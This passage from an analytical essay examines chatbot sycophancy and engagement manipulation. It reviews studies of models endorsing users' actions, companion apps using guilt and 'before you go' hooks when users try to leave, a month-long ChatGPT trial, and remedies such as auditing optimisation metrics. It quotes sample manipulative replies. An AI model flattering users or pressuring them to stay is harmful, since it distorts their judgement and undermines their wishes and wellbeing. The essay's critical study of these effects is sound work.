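- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI didn't promise to stop using thumbs-up data, and it didn't establish that this data caused the increase in sycophancy. It offered an "early assessment" of an update that changed several things at once, and said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases. To isolate the cause, OpenAI would have to train the same update again without the thumbs-up data and compare the two. Without that comparison, its explanation is an informed opinion, though OpenAI is better placed than anyone to judge and the explanation fits what Williams and colleagues found in simulation.

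### Sycophantic advice

ChatGPT was sycophantic before that update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The prompts were general requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and statements about harmful or dishonest acts.

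The researchers report that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. This figure seems to be the average of three gaps in percentage points (48, 51 and 47), since a relative increase cannot be calculated for the Reddit posts, where the human figure is zero. If so, the models endorsed about 87 per cent of actions on general advice, compared with 39 per cent for people. Those rates cover only replies that took a clear position, which for a typical model were 885 of the 3,027 replies on general advice. The models still endorsed more than people did when the researchers counted the other replies in different ways.

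The Reddit result is weaker evidence than it looks. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of the 2,000 cases where readers had blamed the poster. According to the 2025 preprint of the same paper, the models had to answer with only a verdict. A model that chose at random would have sided with the poster about half the time, so this test can't distinguish flattery from poor judgement. Adding posts where readers had backed the poster would help.

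The researchers also ran three experiments on how sycophancy affects people, with 2,405 participants in the US. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored, on 1-to-7 scales, after a sycophantic reply than after a critical one.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
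| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict from their own lives, eight-turn chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

People who had imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. About 75 per cent of them apologised or admitted fault after the critical reply, and 50 per cent after the sycophantic one.

Tone made no significant difference to how people judged the conflict, so a rule against warm or human-like language would not have addressed the problem, at least in this experiment. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may explain part of their effect. Few lists of manipulation techniques would include this kind of omission.

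However, the researchers compared a sycophantic model with a harshly critical one. In the live chats, they told the first to treat the user's actions as reasonable and the second to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results can't show how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from condemnation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, and say that people often took neutral replies as agreement. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

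Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and, in the live chats, were 13 per cent more willing to use the model again. Training a model on these ratings would make it more sycophantic. But most people would prefer a supportive reply to a condemning one, and a chatbot that disagreed tactfully might do nearly as well as a sycophantic one. If so, a company would lose less by making its chatbot honest than these figures suggest.

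### How companion apps respond to goodbyes

When users try to leave, keeping them there goes against their wishes but improves the company's engagement metric. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, by Julian De Freitas and two colleagues, found that an average of 37.4 per cent of replies at that point were manipulative across five apps, with large differences between the apps.

| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes | Carried advertising |
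|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The apps were real, but GPT-4o wrote the users' messages, and each conversation had only four exchanges before the goodbye. A longer relationship might involve more manipulation or less. Real users said goodbye in only 11.5 per cent of conversations on Flourish and 23.2 per cent on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. That share rose above half in the longest conversations, so the heaviest users would see these replies most often.

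The audit can't show that engagement optimisation caused the manipulation. The contrast between the apps suggests it, since Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation and the other five sell paid extras. But Chai, which had published its method for choosing replies that keep people talking, had the lowest rate of the five. On some of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and users create the characters on Character.ai. A character written as a jealous boyfriend will object to a goodbye whatever the company optimises. If users made that character popular, their choices still selected for the behaviour, but the company's training didn't cause it.

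De Freitas and colleagues tested the effects of such replies. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
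|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies to a goodbye kept people in the conversation longer. The published claim of up to 14 times as much engagement fits the number of messages, but the largest increase in time was less than a minute and a half. That is little time in one conversation, though it could add up across millions of them.

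In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint of something left to say made them more curious but no more likely to think that continuing would be fun, so expected enjoyment wasn't why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many stayed polite, including one who told the chatbot, "You take care of yourself too."

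The last column matters most for displacement. Guilt and force made people want to quit the app, but hinting at one more thing kept them longest without having that effect. A company that selected replies for monthly retention might therefore drop the guilt trips and keep these hooks, even without a rule or penalty. Guilt trips would become less common, but users would find it even harder to leave. This prediction rests on people's stated intentions after reading one exchange, so it needs testing on a real app. OpenAI's March 2026 change to reduce teasers in ChatGPT indicates that hooks aren't confined to companion apps.

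### A month of chatbot use

All of these experiments on people lasted a single sitting. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people for four weeks in a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. They asked everyone to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

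People assigned to text used the chatbot for an average of 4.35 minutes a day, compared with 5.56 for the neutral voice and 6.16 for the engaging voice. Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that design affects use. Whether the extra use did harm is less clear. After adjusting for time spent, the researchers found that people with the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people with text (a difference of 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5), and slightly less lonely. But if the engaging voice made people dependent by getting them to talk longer, adjusting for time would hide that effect.

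People who chose to talk for longer ended the month worse off, even allowing for how they had started.

| Outcome at four weeks | Scale | Coefficient for daily time |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | +0.03 |
| Socialising with people | 0–5 | −0.05 |
| Emotional dependence on the chatbot | 1–5 | +0.10 |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | +0.04 |

These associations are small and don't show that the chatbot caused the difference. For example, someone whose relationship ends in the second week may see fewer friends and talk to ChatGPT more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show how participants would have fared without one. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly overall, but Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain this. The heaviest user averaged only 28 minutes a day, far less than the hours some people spend with companion chatbots.

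### Lawsuits and internal records

Families have alleged much greater harm in lawsuits, including those over teenagers' suicides, and Cheng and colleagues mention cases that link sycophantic AI to self-harm. These remain allegations, and the settlement over Sewell Setzer's death meant that no trial tested whether Character.AI's design had contributed to it. Even a verdict would concern only one person and couldn't establish how often engagement optimisation hurts people.

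Lawsuits may be useful mainly because they bring out company records, as the one against TikTok did. An outsider can count the manipulative replies a chatbot gives when users say goodbye, but can't see which metric the company used to choose them, what else it tried, or whether its staff noticed the problem.

A company could test whether training on an engagement signal causes manipulation by randomly assigning real users to models trained with and without one. OpenAI already tests new models on small groups of users, so it has most of what it would need. Field evidence shows that manipulation occurs in products whose makers benefit from engagement, and simulations show that selecting for approval can produce manipulation. Without a randomised comparison, it is plausible but unproven that this kind of selection caused the manipulation in any particular app.

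### Do approval and retention track usefulness?

Companies can argue that people come back to things that help them. OpenAI treats users returning regularly as a sign that its product is useful, and says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Irvine and colleagues' results partly support this argument. Adding a one-second delay to Chai's replies shortened conversations by 3 per cent, which is consistent with people leaving when a product works badly. Choosing replies that users wouldn't want to replace also led more users to return.

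User feedback seems most reliable for detecting bad replies. When Chai's scoring model learned to avoid replies with one or two stars out of four, conversations grew by about 10 per cent. When it learned to aim for four stars, they grew by 1.2 per cent, which was within the margin of error. High approval is less informative because people give it to pleasing replies as well as helpful ones. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study thought flattering replies gave better advice, and OpenAI's trial users liked the model it had to withdraw. In the goodbye experiments, people stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it.

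Learning from complaints and ignoring praise would help a developer fix broken answers, but people also complain about answers they don't want to hear. If a chatbot tells a user to apologise to his sister, he may well press thumbs down. The companies' reply is fairly convincing for fixing a spreadsheet, where the user soon finds out whether the answer worked, but much weaker for personal advice, where a bad answer can feel good for years.

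### Changing the objective

Four remedies target what a company optimises rather than the resulting techniques. The table shows their likely effect on two of the problems described above.

| Remedy | The GPT-4o update | The goodbye hook |
|---|---|---|
| Keep approval and engagement out of rewards | Might have prevented it | Works only if the company also stops choosing replies by engagement |
| Measure long-term benefit | Could catch it, but only after weeks | Could miss it, because each hook costs little |
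| Audit the metrics | Could flag the new signal before release | Could reveal how the app chooses its replies |
| Weaken the financial incentive | Uncertain, since users' approval decided the release | Removes part of the reason to keep it |

The most direct remedy is to keep these signals out of the reward. In a comment reprinted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, called it "risky" to include thumbs-up data at all. But paid raters like flattery too, as El-Sayed and colleagues warned, and a company that trains without engagement data but releases whichever version keeps users longest is still selecting for engagement, only more slowly. A ban on training chatbots for engagement would not cover Chai's system, because it left the chatbot unchanged and chose among its replies. A useful rule would have to cover every point at which a company chooses between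 replies or models. New York's clause for minors is narrower. It applies when a company puts engagement ahead of safety guardrails, so companies can still pursue engagement within them.

A company that never looked at ratings or at how often users return would be slow to notice that an update had broken something. It could use these measures only to find faults, and not to choose between versions that both work, though it would still be tempted to use them for that choice.

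Measuring long-term benefit seems better than measuring approval, and OpenAI's promise to weight long-term satisfaction is a step towards it. But satisfaction and benefit can differ even in the long term. A woman who never apologised to a friend because a chatbot took her side may remain very satisfied with the chatbot. Asking her a month later whether she and her friend are speaking would be more informative than asking whether she is satisfied. Another option is to use Fang and colleagues' scales for loneliness, socialising and dependence.

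Such measures arrive too late and too rarely to train a model that learns from a huge number of comparisons, but a company could still use them to decide whether to release it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year, so it could have run a four-week trial before each one, delaying each release by a month. A small trial would probably miss harm to a small minority, such as the vulnerable 2 per cent of users in Williams and colleagues' simulation.

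Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require audits of models' behaviour before release, using measures like theirs. An audit for sycophancy would have been useful in April 2025, but a behavioural audit can detect only the behaviours it tests for. Auditing the metrics could reveal trouble earlier. An auditor who learned that OpenAI was adding a thumbs-up reward and had no release test for sycophancy could have asked for one before anyone knew how the model would behave, without having to predict which technique it would learn.

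Companies might respond by renaming their metrics. A metric such as "the user didn't ask for a different reply" sounds like a measure of quality, but in Chai's test, using it raised retention twice as much as predicting whether the user would keep talking. Auditors would therefore need to see how using a metric changes the model's replies, as well as how the metric is defined.

Weakening the financial incentive is the least tested remedy. In De Freitas and colleagues' audit, an average of 43 per cent of goodbyes were manipulative on the three apps with advertising, compared with 29 per cent on Replika and Character.ai, which had paid extras but no advertising. Five apps are far too few to support a conclusion, and Chai, which had advertising, had the lowest rate. Subscriptions also give a company a reason to stop people from leaving, even if it earns nothing from an extra hour of conversation.

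The vitamin shop faces a similar choice when it buys its chatbot. If it pays the supplier a commission on every sale, the supplier has an incentive to keep whatever sells, including techniques that neither of them has noticed. A flat fee weakens that incentive until the contract comes up for renewal and the shop compares suppliers by their sales.
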